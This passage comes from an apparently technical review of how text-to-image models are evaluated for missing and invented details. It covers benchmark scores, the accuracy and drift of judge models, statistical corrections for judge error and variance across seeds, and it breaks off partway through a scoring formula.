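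For the prompt "Comb-pattern pottery BCE 8000", one question is about the surface markings, which are scratches in the textbook figure but circular motifs on DALL·E 3's pot. Someone writing a question from the prompt alone would probably ask only whether the pot has a comb pattern, and GPT-4o answered "comb" for both pictures. The test can therefore detect an invented decoration if it conflicts with a documented fact.

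The score is the share of questions that a judge answers correctly from the picture. Lim and colleagues published the scores below for the textbook pictures and the two older models. The scores for the three newer models come from *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

| Source of the pictures | Science | History |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.398 | 0.579 |
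| DALL·E 3 | 0.661 | 0.666 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.728 | 0.667 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.818 | 0.796 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.826 | 0.806 |
| Textbooks | 0.856 | 0.873 |

Gemini scores within 0.03 of real science figures, so the test has little room to distinguish better models. Real figures score below 1 because some questions are faulty or the judge misreads the picture. Only about half of them are marked correct on all five questions.

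The table probably exaggerates the progress since DALL·E 3. The older models' scores appear to come from the pictures the students had picked as the worst of ten, and GPT-4o took DALL·E 3's errors into account when it wrote the questions. Neither disadvantage applied to the newer models. Lim and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-4o's scores and people's, but it is based on only ten pictures.

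Tian and colleagues built a harder test, FIG-Eval, with 514 prompts and 4,093 true-or-false questions. One prompt asks for two humanoid robots, Tesla's Optimus and Unitree's G1, shaking hands. The prompt gives no heights, but Optimus is about 173 cm tall and the G1 about 127 cm, so a picture of two equally tall robots is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 34.6% on the test, and 81.8% when it was given text and reference pictures that supplied the facts, so most of its errors came from missing knowledge rather than an inability to draw the details. The 34.6% score is a poor guide to performance on everyday prompts, because Tian and colleagues removed every prompt that current models could already illustrate correctly from memory.

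### Is a plausible addition a fault?

We can't use a textbook to check whether a vase belongs near a cat. Chen, Deng and colleagues argue for letting a system fill in such details because users leave most of a scene unspecified. When the language model that expands their requests adds too little, the pictures often look too simple and less realistic.

Their experiment compared six levels of description, from a basic list of objects to one that also covered the setting, positions, actions, depth and photography. A vision-language judge preferred pictures from the fullest descriptions to those from the sparsest by a net 26 percentage points over 150 prompts. Pictures from the fullest descriptions also matched the original requests better, with Soft-TIFA's geometric mean on GenEval 2 rising from 46.8 to 57.7. Adding detail evidently doesn't have to make a picture less faithful to the request.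 But no people judged the pictures in this comparison, and each level had its own specially trained generator, so the added details may not explain all of the improvement.

When Li and colleagues put the critic's additions back into their training method, the geometric mean fell from 30.7 to 26.5. This seems to conflict with ByteDance's finding, but the two are compatible. ByteDance's language model chooses details to suit each request, whereas Li and colleagues' generator learned to add the scenery the critic favours to every kind of request.

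The case against additions is strongest when they recur. Kasaei and Rohban count them as hallucinations because they come from a model's learned biases, and those biases can cause practical problems. Yin and colleagues trained image classifiers on generated pictures. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points when they chose the fast model's pictures to match the slow model's colours, and by 7.5 points for the group on which the classifier did worst. Yet they stress that no individual picture in such a comparison is incorrect.

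Whether an added detail is a problem also depends on the picture's purpose. The vase is harmless in a story illustration, but a buyer who sees it in a shop's advertisement for the chair might expect to receive it. Chen, Deng and colleagues are stricter when a picture serves as a record. Their measure of how well a caption describes a photograph penalizes unsupported details more heavily than missing ones.

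It therefore makes sense to report additions separately from omissions, naming each added object and how often it appears across seeds. Some scoring rubrics deduct a fixed number of points for any added object, but this penalizes a rug under the chair as much as a second cat on it. Users who want no extras can ask for "nothing else in the room", though the example of beds without pillows suggests that a model may not comply.

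## How far can the tests be trusted, and can their errors be corrected?

A judge model can overlook a missing key or report a visible key as missing. Automatic tests are fairly good at ranking pictures made from the same prompt, but worse at estimating how often a generator fails. A test that gave the right failure rate for one generator can be far off for a newer one. Simple arithmetic can correct the estimate if the tester knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, but the correction becomes unreliable when omissions are rare.

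### Ordering pictures by their errors

People who propose a metric usually test it on their own pictures and ratings, which may suit it. Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, built a shared test called T2IScoreScore from 165 "semantic error graphs". Each graph has one prompt and between 4 and 76 pictures, grouped by what they get wrong. For the cat prompt, the groups might be correct pictures, pictures missing the key, pictures with a blue collar, and pictures with both errors. A good metric should give lower scores as errors add up along any path in the graph. The test never compares the missing key with the blue collar, since people can reasonably disagree about which is worse.

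The researchers filled some graphs with images generated from a separate prompt for each group, such as "a Christmas tree with lights" to imitate a picture that lacks the requested teddy bear. They filled others with stock photographs. The hardest and most realistic graphs contain mistakes that generators made when given the full prompt. Three people checked every graph.

The ordering score is the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between a metric's scores and the number of errors, averaged over the paths, where 100% means that more errors always bring a lower score. The separation score compares neighbouring groups X and Y with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

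D = max over s of |F_X(s) − F_Y(s)|,

where F_X(s) is the share of pictures in X that score at most s. D is 1 if the two groups' scores don't overlap and 0 if they have the same distribution.

| Metric | Ordering, all graphs | Ordering, generators' own errors | Separation, all graphs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 69.3 | 90.7 |
| ALIGNScore (the same idea with another encoder) | 73.9 | 62.6 | 92.8 |
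| TIFA with GPT-4V | 77.9 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| DSG with GPT-4V | 79.6 | 73.0 | 84.2 |
| LLMScore, overall rating | 57.7 | 54.1 | 73.5 |
| LLMScore, error count | 48.8 | 54.4 | 73.6 |
| VIEScore | 37.8 | 33.2 | 51.8 |

DSG, the best question-based metric, beat CLIPScore by 8 points at ordering the pictures, but by less than 4 on the generators' own errors. It needed roughly a million times as much computation as CLIPScore. The caption-based metrics did worst, at 38 to 58. The paper counts VIEScore as caption-based, although it has a vision-language model rate the picture directly. CLIPScore separated the groups better than any question-based metric did.

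The two measures are biased in opposite directions. CLIPScore gives nearly every picture a different score, which lowers its result on the ordering measure when pictures have the same number of errors. If four pictures have 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors, scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a perfect correlation, but 1, 0.51, 0.49 and 0 give only 0.95. Saxon and colleagues point out this bias, but their separation measure has the opposite one. It ignores which group scores higher, and chance differences between small groups raise its result. With three pictures per group, random numbers would average 57%, while a question-based test that misses the error and scores all six pictures the same gets 0.

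A third measure, which takes the direction into account, divides the gap between neighbouring groups' average scores by the metric's standard deviation over all pictures. DSG with GPT-4V does better than CLIPScore on this measure, at 1.10 against 0.90. CLIPScore's lead in separation is therefore weak evidence that it detects errors better.

The ordering result is still a good reason not to assume that a metric is better because it takes more compute. It shows that CLIPScore can often rank several pictures of one prompt when the errors are as prominent as a missing teddy bear. But you can't tell from a ranking which atom is wrong or how many pictures lack the key, and the pictures come from SDXL and older generators.

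Nobody appears to have rerun the test with 2026 judges. Saxon and colleagues got mixed results from a better judge, although they expected diminishing returns. On the generators' own errors, replacing an older judge, mPLUG, with GPT-4V raised TIFA only from 68.2 to 69.5 but raised DSG from 58.4 to 73.0. A newer judge also made TIFA much more accurate on the EvalMuse-40K labels. The gap between CLIPScore and the question-based metrics, which was small in 2024, is therefore probably larger today.

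### GenEval's growing gap

GenEval, the detector-based test from 2023, is the best-documented case of benchmark drift, the growing gap between a fixed automatic test and human judgment. Kamath and colleagues generated pictures for its 553 prompts with eight models. Because six of the models had been trained on rewritten prompts, the researchers also generated a second set of pictures from expanded versions of the prompts. Three people judged each picture, for 23,226 annotations in all. They answered separate questions about the picture's match with the prompt and its quality, which helped them distinguish ugly pictures from incorrect ones.

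The table shows the results for the original prompts. The last column is a calculation explained below it.

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Difference | Score expected from a judge with constant 83% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | +2.4 | 45 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | −3.1 | 54 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | −5.4 | 67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | −7.4 | 68 |
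| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | −10.1 | 65 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | −8.9 | 75 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | −11.0 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | −17.7 | 78 |

Kamath and colleagues blame GenEval's errors on the change in how generated pictures look. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO photographs, which usually show dining tables from above with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a plain dining table, the detector labelled it a bench and GenEval marked the picture as wrong.

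Much of the gap could have appeared even if the detector had stayed equally accurate. When GenEval came out, it agreed with people on 83% of pictures. Suppose it accepts 83% of correct pictures and 17% of wrong ones, whatever the generator. If people accept a share h of the pictures, the expected GenEval score is

0.83h + 0.17(1 − h).

For Stable Diffusion 2.1, mistaken acceptances slightly outnumber mistaken rejections, so the score is about 2.5 points too high. Gemini makes so few wrong pictures that few can be accepted by mistake, so its score is nearly 15 points too low. For all eight generators, the expected scores are within 4 points of the real ones. A widening gap therefore doesn't prove that a test has become less accurate on individual pictures.

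However, a constant accuracy can't explain all the results. GenEval ranks Gemini below Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked it first. With rewritten prompts, Qwen-Image scored 87.2, which is higher than any model could score with a judge that rejects 17% of correct pictures. The detector is evidently more accurate on some generators than on others, which is worse for a leaderboard than a bias that affects every model equally.

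The low scores also hid the fact that the test had become too easy. People accepted 96.7% of the pictures Gemini made from rewritten prompts, yet many papers still report gains of 2 or 3 points on GenEval as progress.

Another check agrees with the audit. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that inspects its own pictures and edits or redraws them until they pass. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of the 227 pictures that GenEval rejected, including 35 of the 41 rejected for a wrong count and all 16 rejected because one of two objects was missing. The check covered only rejected pictures, so it does not give a false-rejection rate. GenEval gave the system 90% overall. If GPT-5.5 was right about the rejected pictures and GenEval was right about the accepted ones, the true figure would be about 98%.

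Newer judges also become less accurate as generators change. When Kamath and colleagues scored pictures with VQAScore using three Qwen models released between August 2024 and September 2025, each model agreed well with people on generators older than itself and less well on later ones. Asking about one atom at a time reduced the drop. Part of the drop may come from subtler errors in newer pictures rather than an unfamiliar style, since GPT-5 also did worse on newer generators in Saito and colleagues' caption tests. Either way, a judge's accuracy on last year's pictures doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on this year's.

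### Metrics that disagree with one another

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve metrics with human ratings of 2,400 pictures from older generators. No metric was best in more than two of the eight categories.

DA Score, which measures whether each object has its requested attributes, had the highest correlation for colours, at 0.77. ImageReward, which is trained on human preferences, was best for shapes and textures, and VQAScore was best for complex prompts. The highest correlations were much lower for number (0.53, by TIFA) and for three-dimensional positions such as "inside" (0.43, by DSG). CLIPScore was never the best, and reached only 0.22 for number. The question-based scores also clustered near 1, which makes it hard to distinguish good pictures from better ones.

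CLIPScore looks weaker here than in T2IScoreScore, but the tasks differ. T2IScoreScore compares pictures made from the same prompt. Kasaei and colleagues compared scores across prompts, so a metric also has to give similar scores to equally good pictures of different scenes.

Koroglu, Jeanneret and colleagues (2026), in *JoLT*, found even less agreement. Their system generates very large, crowded pictures from long prompts, such as one for a print shop in a flooded hotel, with reed boats and citrus trees. They scored 1,600 pictures with nine metrics of how well a picture matches its prompt. The average correlation between two metrics was 0.245. Two versions of DSG correlated at 0.88, but no two metrics from different families correlated above 0.48.

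Koroglu and colleagues conclude that the metrics measure substantially different things, but noise could produce a similar average correlation. If two metrics each correlate at 0.5 with the true quality of the match, and their errors are unrelated, they correlate with each other at only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Noise doesn't explain the results for one of the nine metrics, LMM4LMM, a trained judge that rates the whole match at once. Its correlation with every other metric was between −0.08 and 0.08.

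Koroglu and colleagues also rely on that judge, LMM4LMM. It rated their system level with the best of three competitors, while the metrics that check the prompt's elements all ranked it last. People's ratings agreed more with LMM4LMM's. They said the new system matched the prompt better in 69% and 68% of comparisons with two competitors, and had no clear preference between it and the third.

The people comparing the pictures may have misjudged some details. They saw two crowded pictures side by side, and a more detailed picture may seem a better match even when a requested object is missing. Koroglu and colleagues suggest that the added detail can crowd out requested elements and make the individual checks fail. An overall preference is the wrong standard for someone who needs to know whether the key is there, and a careful count of atoms by people would be stronger evidence.

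### What current judges get wrong

The newest judges are accurate on most single questions. *AtelierEval* (2026), a benchmark for people and language models that write image prompts, tested four judges on yes-or-no questions about pictures that experts had labelled. GPT-5.4 was right 93.4% of the time, GPT-5.2 91.8%, Gemini 3 Pro 90.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 86.1%.

Small error rates add up over a long prompt. If each model's mistakes were independent, GPT-5.4 would judge all ten atoms of a cat picture correctly only 51% of the time (0.934 to the tenth power), and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 22%. A test that requires all ten atoms to pass would then fail a large share of perfect pictures.

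Mistakes are more common for some kinds of atom than for others. On GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues found that judge models were stricter than people about verbs such as "chasing", but agreed with human judgment fairly well elsewhere. The checks inside the EPIC system have the same weakness. Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review 1,000 of them. When the system marked a requirement as satisfied, it was right 91.7% of the time, but it marked as satisfied only 61.8% of the requirements that the pictures met, and only 36.7% of those about actions and roles. These missed passes cause some unnecessary redrawing in EPIC, and in a measurement they would make a good generator look bad.

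A tiny key may also be lost when a judge shrinks the picture. Koroglu and colleagues note that three popular preference scorers shrink pictures as much as CLIPScore does. Judges that accept larger inputs should do better, but their average accuracy over all kinds of atom is weak evidence of how well they detect a key under a chair. To test this, one could take pictures that contain a key, edit the key out of half of them, and count how often the judge detects that it is missing.

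Some errors occur before the judge sees a picture. EPIC uses a language model to turn each prompt into a list of requirements, and the judge doesn't check for anything the list leaves out. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the list complete for 97.6% of the template-based prompts in GenEval 2, but for only 73.5% of those in DrawBench, an older set of more varied prompts.

### Rewarding the score

Many developers use metrics to improve pictures as well as to grade them. Kasaei and colleagues mention three such methods. ReNO adjusts the starting noise to raise CLIPScore and three preference scores. ImageSelect makes several pictures and keeps the one ImageReward rates highest. DPOK trains the generator itself using ImageReward's ratings.

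Using the same judge to select pictures and to grade them can inflate a system's score. Suppose 10% of a generator's pictures are correct, and a judge accepts 95% of correct pictures and 15% of wrong ones. The system keeps drawing until the judge accepts a picture. Of every 1,000 pictures drawn, the judge accepts 95 correct ones and 135 wrong ones, so only 41% of the accepted pictures are correct. If the same judge then grades the accepted pictures and repeats its verdicts, the system scores 100%.

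Training can have a similar effect, as LAFITE's inflated CLIPScore showed. Li and colleagues' sunset pictures showed that a question-based score can rise while a generator learns an unwanted pattern. Neither case shows how fast a question-based score loses its value as a reward.

More recent evidence comes from EPIC, which chooses and edits pictures rather than training a model. On DrawBench, it raised VQAScore from 0.856 to 0.896. But in a blind comparison with 2,400 pairs of ratings, people did not rate its pictures as matching the prompt significantly better than those from any of four alternatives, including the unassisted generator. ImageReward fell from 1.21 to 1.04.

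EPIC raised the prompt-level Soft-TIFA score on GenEval 2 from 34.2 to 71.5, but the human comparison covered only DrawBench. Some of the gain may reflect a bias shared by the system and its scorer, because a Qwen3-VL model helps EPIC decide when a picture is good enough, and the same model did the scoring in a repeat with five seeds. But separate detectors make most of EPIC's decisions, and when Mun and colleagues let the Qwen model make them all, the score fell to 63.7. Shared bias would more likely have raised it. Much of the gain is probably real, and a few hundred human labels on the GenEval 2 pictures would show how much.

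### Fresh prompts

Once a benchmark's prompts are public, developers can also tune a model to them, deliberately or not. In *DynT2I-Eval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose generating new prompts continually. Their program splits 14,845 long descriptions of photographs into parts such as subject, setting and logical constraints. It then recombines the parts at a chosen difficulty, with about a trillion combinations possible, and a language model turns each combination into a prompt. Each prompt used to test whether an image matches its prompt comes with a checklist of requirements.

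To show why fresh prompts matter, the researchers drew four sets of 500 prompts. They tried 26 combinations of settings for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the first set, then tested the one with the highest VQAScore on the other three, where it ranked 23rd, 21st and 22nd. It kept at most 14% of its advantage over the default settings, and on one set it did worse than they did. For FLUX.2-klein-4B, the settings that scored best on the first set ranked between 3rd and 6th of 24 on the others, but their advantage over the default also disappeared.

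Picking the best of 26 noisy results favours lucky ones, so some of this drop would occur even without any real tuning to the prompts. In both cases, the remedy is to choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another.

Raw scores are hard to compare over time when the prompts change. Wang and colleagues therefore have a judge compare two models' pictures of the same prompt twice, reversing the order the second time. A rating system similar to those used in chess turns the results into a leaderboard. The judge agreed with people about which picture matched the prompt better in 84.7% of 150 cases.

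New prompts don't correct the judge's errors. GenEval's detector would have mistaken Bagel's table for a bench just as easily in a new prompt as in an old one. A model's rank on a leaderboard also doesn't show how often it will leave out the key, because even the best of twelve models may omit it half the time.

### Correcting the rate

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Two properties of the judge matter. Sensitivity is the share of real omissions that it flags. Specificity is the share of pictures without an omission that it correctly leaves alone. If the true omission rate is π, the judge flags a share

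f = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge flags the key as missing in 12% of the cat pictures, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.80, or 8.75%, and more than a third of the flags are false alarms.

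If the same judge flags only 4%, the formula gives −0.01 / 0.80, or −1.25%, which is impossible for an omission rate. A judge with this specificity should flag 5% of the pictures even if every one contains a key, so 4% means that chance lowered the count or that the judge is more specific than the tester believed. It doesn't show that the generator never omits the key. When the true omission rate is below a few per cent, the judge's false alarms outnumber the real omissions.

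Specificity matters most when omissions are uncommon. With 12% flagged, assuming a sensitivity of 0.90 instead of 0.80 lowers the corrected rate only from 9.3% to 8.2%, while assuming a specificity of 0.97 instead of 0.93 raises it from 6.4% to 11.0%.

Both properties have to be estimated from pictures that people have checked, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the tester has 1,000 generated pictures, each from a different prompt, and estimates the judge's error rates from 200 pictures with omissions and 200 without. The 95% range around 8.75% is then about 4.4% to 13.1%, compared with 6.2% to 11.3% if the error rates were known exactly. Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so further human checks would help most on pictures without omissions.

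When omissions are rare, it is better to have people check the judge's flags. If the judge flags 40 of 1,000 pictures, people can look at all 40 and might confirm 25 omissions. They also check a random 200 of the 960 unflagged pictures. If they find one omission there, the best estimate is about five among all 960, which brings the total to about 30, or 3%. A rate based on one omission in 200 pictures is very uncertain, so the total could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5% to about 5%, but the estimate no longer depends on an assumed specificity.

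The correction fails if the error rates were measured on different pictures from the ones being scored. Assuming, as above, that GenEval is 83% accurate on both right and wrong pictures would raise Gemini's score from 75.4 to 88.5 and Qwen-Image's from 81.4 to 97.6. People gave them 93.1 and 92.4. Both corrected scores are closer to the human ones, but Qwen-Image is still wrongly ahead of Gemini, by a wider margin than before. Applying the same formula to every model cannot change their order, so each generator needs its own human-checked sample, preferably with separate error rates for objects, counts and relations.

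The three annotators in the GenEval audit disagreed on 15% of the pictures, so their majority vote may sometimes be wrong, but the correction formula treats it as the truth. The formula also needs yes-or-no verdicts, so it can't correct an average of probabilities such as Soft-TIFA's.

### Seeds, prompts and atoms that fail together

Benchmark scores also vary with the random seed. Mun and colleagues ran FLUX.2-Klein-9B on 240 GenEval 2 prompts with five seeds each. The prompt-level score averaged 35.7 with a standard deviation of 1.9 points between seeds, while the atom-level score varied by only 0.6. Two runs of the same model would therefore often differ by 2 or 3 points at the prompt level, about the size of the improvements many papers report. With all 800 prompts, the prompt-level standard deviation should fall to about 1 point.

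Several seeds per prompt reduce this noise, but they are not a substitute for more prompts, because some prompts are hard whatever the seed. If r is the correlation between outcomes for the same prompt, m seeds per prompt inflate the variance of the average by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r.

An r of about 0.2 would fit Betti and colleagues' test of an early Stable Diffusion model with eleven seeds per prompt, if the prompts' success rates follow a beta distribution. At that value, 100 prompts with ten seeds each give only as much information as about 360 independent pictures, while 250 prompts with four seeds each give as much as about 625. For the same number of pictures, more prompts therefore give a more precise estimate of the overall rate. Extra seeds help show whether a particular prompt, such as the cat prompt, fails occasionally or nearly always.

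Ignoring such clusters can also make a ranking less accurate. Wang and colleagues simulated their leaderboard and compared its ranking with the true order of the models. After 1,500 rounds, the rank correlation was 0.88 under normal conditions and 0.61 when disturbances affected whole groups of related prompts.

Wrong atoms also cluster within a picture. A missing key makes two atoms wrong and a missing chair makes four wrong, so 1,000 cat pictures with ten atoms each provide far fewer than 10,000 independent pieces of evidence. A judge's mistakes can cluster too. If it misidentifies the chair as a stool, it may answer "no" to every question that mentions a chair.

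The share of perfect pictures can't be calculated from atom-level accuracy, partly because errors can cluster in the same pictures. If a model gets half of all four-atom pictures completely wrong and the rest completely right, its atom-level and prompt-level accuracy are both 50%. If the same errors fell independently, only 6% of the pictures would be perfect. Uneven difficulty lowers the share of perfect pictures, because one hard atom is enough to fail a picture whose other atoms are easy. On GenEval 2, Qwen-Image got 99% of objects right but only 60% of relative positions.

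A tester can estimate the uncertainty in any of these scores by drawing whole prompts at random from the results, with replacement, and recalculating the score a few thousand times. Each draw should include all of a prompt's seeds and atoms, so that the estimate accounts for any related failures within a prompt.

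## How often do current models omit or invent details?

The error rate depends on what one counts. If a model gets each atom wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get at least one of the cat prompt's ten atoms wrong in 65% of its pictures (1 − 0.9^10). At 1% per atom, the figure is 10%. A prompt with more atoms would raise both figures. The best current models draw nearly every main object that a prompt names, but they make many more mistakes with numbers, positions and actions. Researchers have seldom counted the details that models add.

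### Scores for the models of 2026

GenEval 2 is useful for studying the effect of prompt length because its 800 prompts include 100 of each length from 3 to 10 atoms. Kamath and colleagues made the prompts by randomly combining words from lists of 40 objects, 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), 9 relations and the numbers from two to seven. The prompts are deliberately odd, such as the ten-atom "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants".

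*Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 scores 63.4 on these prompts in a single attempt, while the original Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) scores 44.6. Both scores come from a judge model and are averages of Soft-TIFA's geometric mean. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, that measure was 3 to 14 points higher than the share of pictures that people accepted, which was 31.0% for the original Nano Banana. If the gap for Nano Banana 2 falls in the same range, about 50% to 60% of its pictures are fully correct.

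The judge gave Nano Banana 2 an average of 97.0 for objects, 95.1 for attributes, 83.7 for positions, 76.4 for counts and 56.1 for verbs such as "chasing". The verb score is probably too low. When Kamath and colleagues compared the judge with people on four generators from 2024 and 2025, the judge's average score for verbs was 31.4, while people marked 65.0% as correct.

If errors are independent and occur at these rates, and if "wearing", "sitting on" and "lying under" all count as positions, Nano Banana 2 would get all ten atoms of the cat prompt right about 45% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because a cat on a chair is a much more ordinary scene than a flamingo playing with a sheep, and the cat prompt contains no numbers.

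Newer releases don't always score higher. Alibaba's Qwen-Image scores 33.8 on GenEval 2, and a later version, Qwen-Image-2512, scores 29.0, although the two figures come from different studies.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests the limits of the newest models with 801 deliberately difficult prompts. Examples include 23 dice that add up to 131 and a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first answers some easy questions about the picture, and a single "no" gives it a score of zero. For most of the hard requirements, the judge then has boxes or lines drawn over the picture, and a program measures them. On 117 hard questions, this method raised agreement with people from 68.4% to 91.5%.

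The strict score is the share of pictures that meet every hard requirement. Nano Banana Pro led the text-to-image models with 23.9%, ahead of Seedream 5.0 Pro (15.1%), GPT Image 2.5 (14.9%) and Nano Banana 2 (12.4%). OpenAI's scores have risen with each release, from 5.2% for GPT Image 1 to 6.0%, 10.2% and then 14.9% for GPT Image 2.5.

These rates are a poor guide to everyday requests, and many of the failures aren't omissions. A picture can show all 23 dice and still fail because they add up to the wrong total, 130. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that wrote web-page code to draw each picture, scored 40.5%, which suggests that part of the difficulty is working out the scene rather than drawing it. The scores exclude pictures in which the judge couldn't place its boxes or lines. This happened more often with weaker models, so the models weren't scored on exactly the same prompts.

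In *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that leading models have "largely saturated basic prompt following" and that tests should focus on realism and creativity. They tested 18 models on 1,000 prompts, half short and half long, in English and Chinese. A judge model trained on labels from 80 people from art academies rated each picture on 56 points. GPT Image 2 came first, with 65.2 out of 100 in English and 64.7 in Chinese. Even the best models scored below 44 on physical logic, anatomy, animals and contact between objects.

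The overall rating mixes accuracy with beauty and originality, so a score of 65 doesn't mean 35% of the details are wrong. The benchmark also comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen Image 2.0 Pro ranked fifth. Its claim about saturation is true of the short prompts in the original GenEval, which the best models almost always satisfy. GenEval 2 shows that models become unreliable at the same skills when one prompt combines several of them.

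### What people found on GenEval 2

The most reliable rates come from human checks of models from 2025 and earlier. Kamath and colleagues took each generator's pictures for half of the GenEval 2 prompts and had one person check each picture atom by atom. One checker per picture was probably enough, because in a pilot with three checkers, all three agreed on 91% of 200 items.

Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts had the best result, with 35.8% of its pictures fully correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image reached 32.3%, also with rewritten prompts. Each figure is based on about 400 pictures, so the difference could be due to chance. The next table gives the share of atoms that people marked as correct when the prompts were not rewritten.

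| Kind of atom | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | FLUX.1-dev (2024) | Qwen-Image (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | 55.1% | 88.4% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Attributes | 30.4% | 68.3% | 85.6% | 91.4% |
| Verbs | 17.8% | 44.4% | 71.1% | 86.7% |
| Positions | 11.7% | 37.0% | 60.2% | 70.2% |
| Counts | 22.3% | 55.6% | 70.3% | 70.1% |

In three years, the share of requested objects that were missing or unrecognisable fell from 45% to 1%. The rate is probably higher for a small detail such as a key under a chair. GenEval 2 names at most three kinds of object per prompt, and they are usually the main subjects of the picture. A small key is easier for the generator to omit and for the person checking to overlook.

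Many of the remaining attribute errors are misbindings. Counts have improved least among the newest models, and three in ten are still wrong.

As prompts get longer, the share of fully correct pictures falls faster than it would if errors were independent. Gemini got 84.4% of all atoms right. If its errors were independent and equally likely for every atom, it would get everything right for 60% of three-atom prompts and 18% of ten-atom prompts. People judged 58% and 4% of the pictures fully correct. The 4% is only two pictures out of 50, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 18% and 4%. Long prompts contain more relations, and each object has more neighbours whose colour or number it can take on. FLUX.1-dev's share of fully correct pictures fell from 48% at three atoms to zero at eight or more.

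### Twenty-seven kinds of failure

GenEval 2's five kinds of atom leave out much of what people request, such as written text or the effect of one event on another. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) defines 27 types of failure, starting from users' complaints. The researchers wrote 25 to 30 prompts by hand to provoke each type, and people judged whether the pictures showed that failure. Each prompt tests only one type, so a picture with the right colours can pass a colour test even if an object is missing.

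FLUX.1-dev did best of the five open models tested, with 51.0% of its pictures free of the failure being tested, compared with 21.1% for SDXL. Results varied widely by category. FLUX.1-dev put colours on the right objects in 93% of the pictures that tested this, but it obeyed only 25% of the prompts that ruled something out, such as a request for a park with no trees.

None of the five models got any of Hayes and colleagues' counting prompts right, including one that asks for exactly two red apples and three yellow bananas on a plate. Yet people marked 55.6% of FLUX.1-dev's counts on GenEval 2 as correct. Both results can be true because a prompt with two numbers fails if either is wrong, and Hayes and colleagues chose prompts they expected to be difficult. There were also about 30 prompts, so a model that got none right could still have a true success rate of up to 10%.

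The effect of length is clearest for written text. On average across the five models, 52% of pictures had the right text when the requested text was three tokens long, 14% at ten tokens, 1% at twenty and none at fifty.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier. The data have since grown, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *FineGRAIN (T2I)* now provides human labels for about 17 models on 760 prompts. These models include Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 1.5, so researchers can calculate human-judged rates for some newer systems.

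### When an early mistake stays in the picture

Most of these generators are diffusion models. InfiHall-Bench, Qiao and colleagues' benchmark, focuses on autoregressive models, particularly the Infinity family. Its 411 prompts average 20 words and combine attributes, positions, actions, parts of objects and settings. A judge model, Qwen3.7-Plus, rates each picture from 0 to 10, and the paper reports the averages on a 100-point scale.

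Infinity-8B scored 65.8 overall, close to the 67.1 of FLUX.1-dev, the best diffusion model in the comparison. Both models were weak on actions, where Infinity-8B scored 64.5 and FLUX.1-dev 66.9, and on positions, where they scored 56.6 and 54.1. Infinity-8B scored much higher on settings (96.1) and attributes (88.9). The comparison may be slightly unfair to Infinity, because the instructions for writing the prompts called for ones that Infinity was likely to fail.

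The model Infinity predicts a coarse version of the picture, then progressively finer ones. Qiao and colleagues inspected these intermediate versions for a prompt about a man carrying a folded chair behind a bicycle. By the fifth version, a grid of 12 by 12 tokens, the man was pushing or riding the bicycle, and the chair wasn't clearly in his hands. Later versions sharpened this scene without correcting it. Other errors became permanent at other stages.

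Qiao and colleagues conclude that later stages rarely repair such errors. This is plausible and resembles the early divergence in faulty diffusion pictures. But their evidence comes from inspecting failures, which can't show how often a model corrects an early mistake.

They also trained the models further, giving more weight to tokens the models predicted with low confidence. Overall scores rose by 7.3 points for the smallest model and 1.7 for Infinity-8B. Ordinary training on the same pictures accounted for most of the gain in the two weaker models, but only about a third in Infinity-8B.

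### Missing and invented elements

Unlike GenEval 2, FineGRAIN and InfiHall-Bench, *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) includes a general count of unrequested objects, for four commercial systems. Its prompts are people's descriptions of real photographs. A language model rated about 7,000 of these descriptions for difficulty, and the researchers used 48 of the hardest.

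For each picture, GPT-5.4-Pro writes four to eight requirements from the prompt and a list of possible faults, such as extra objects, garbled text or malformed limbs. Gemini 3.1 Pro then decides which requirements the picture meets and which faults it has. The score is

max(0, (E − P) / T) × 100,

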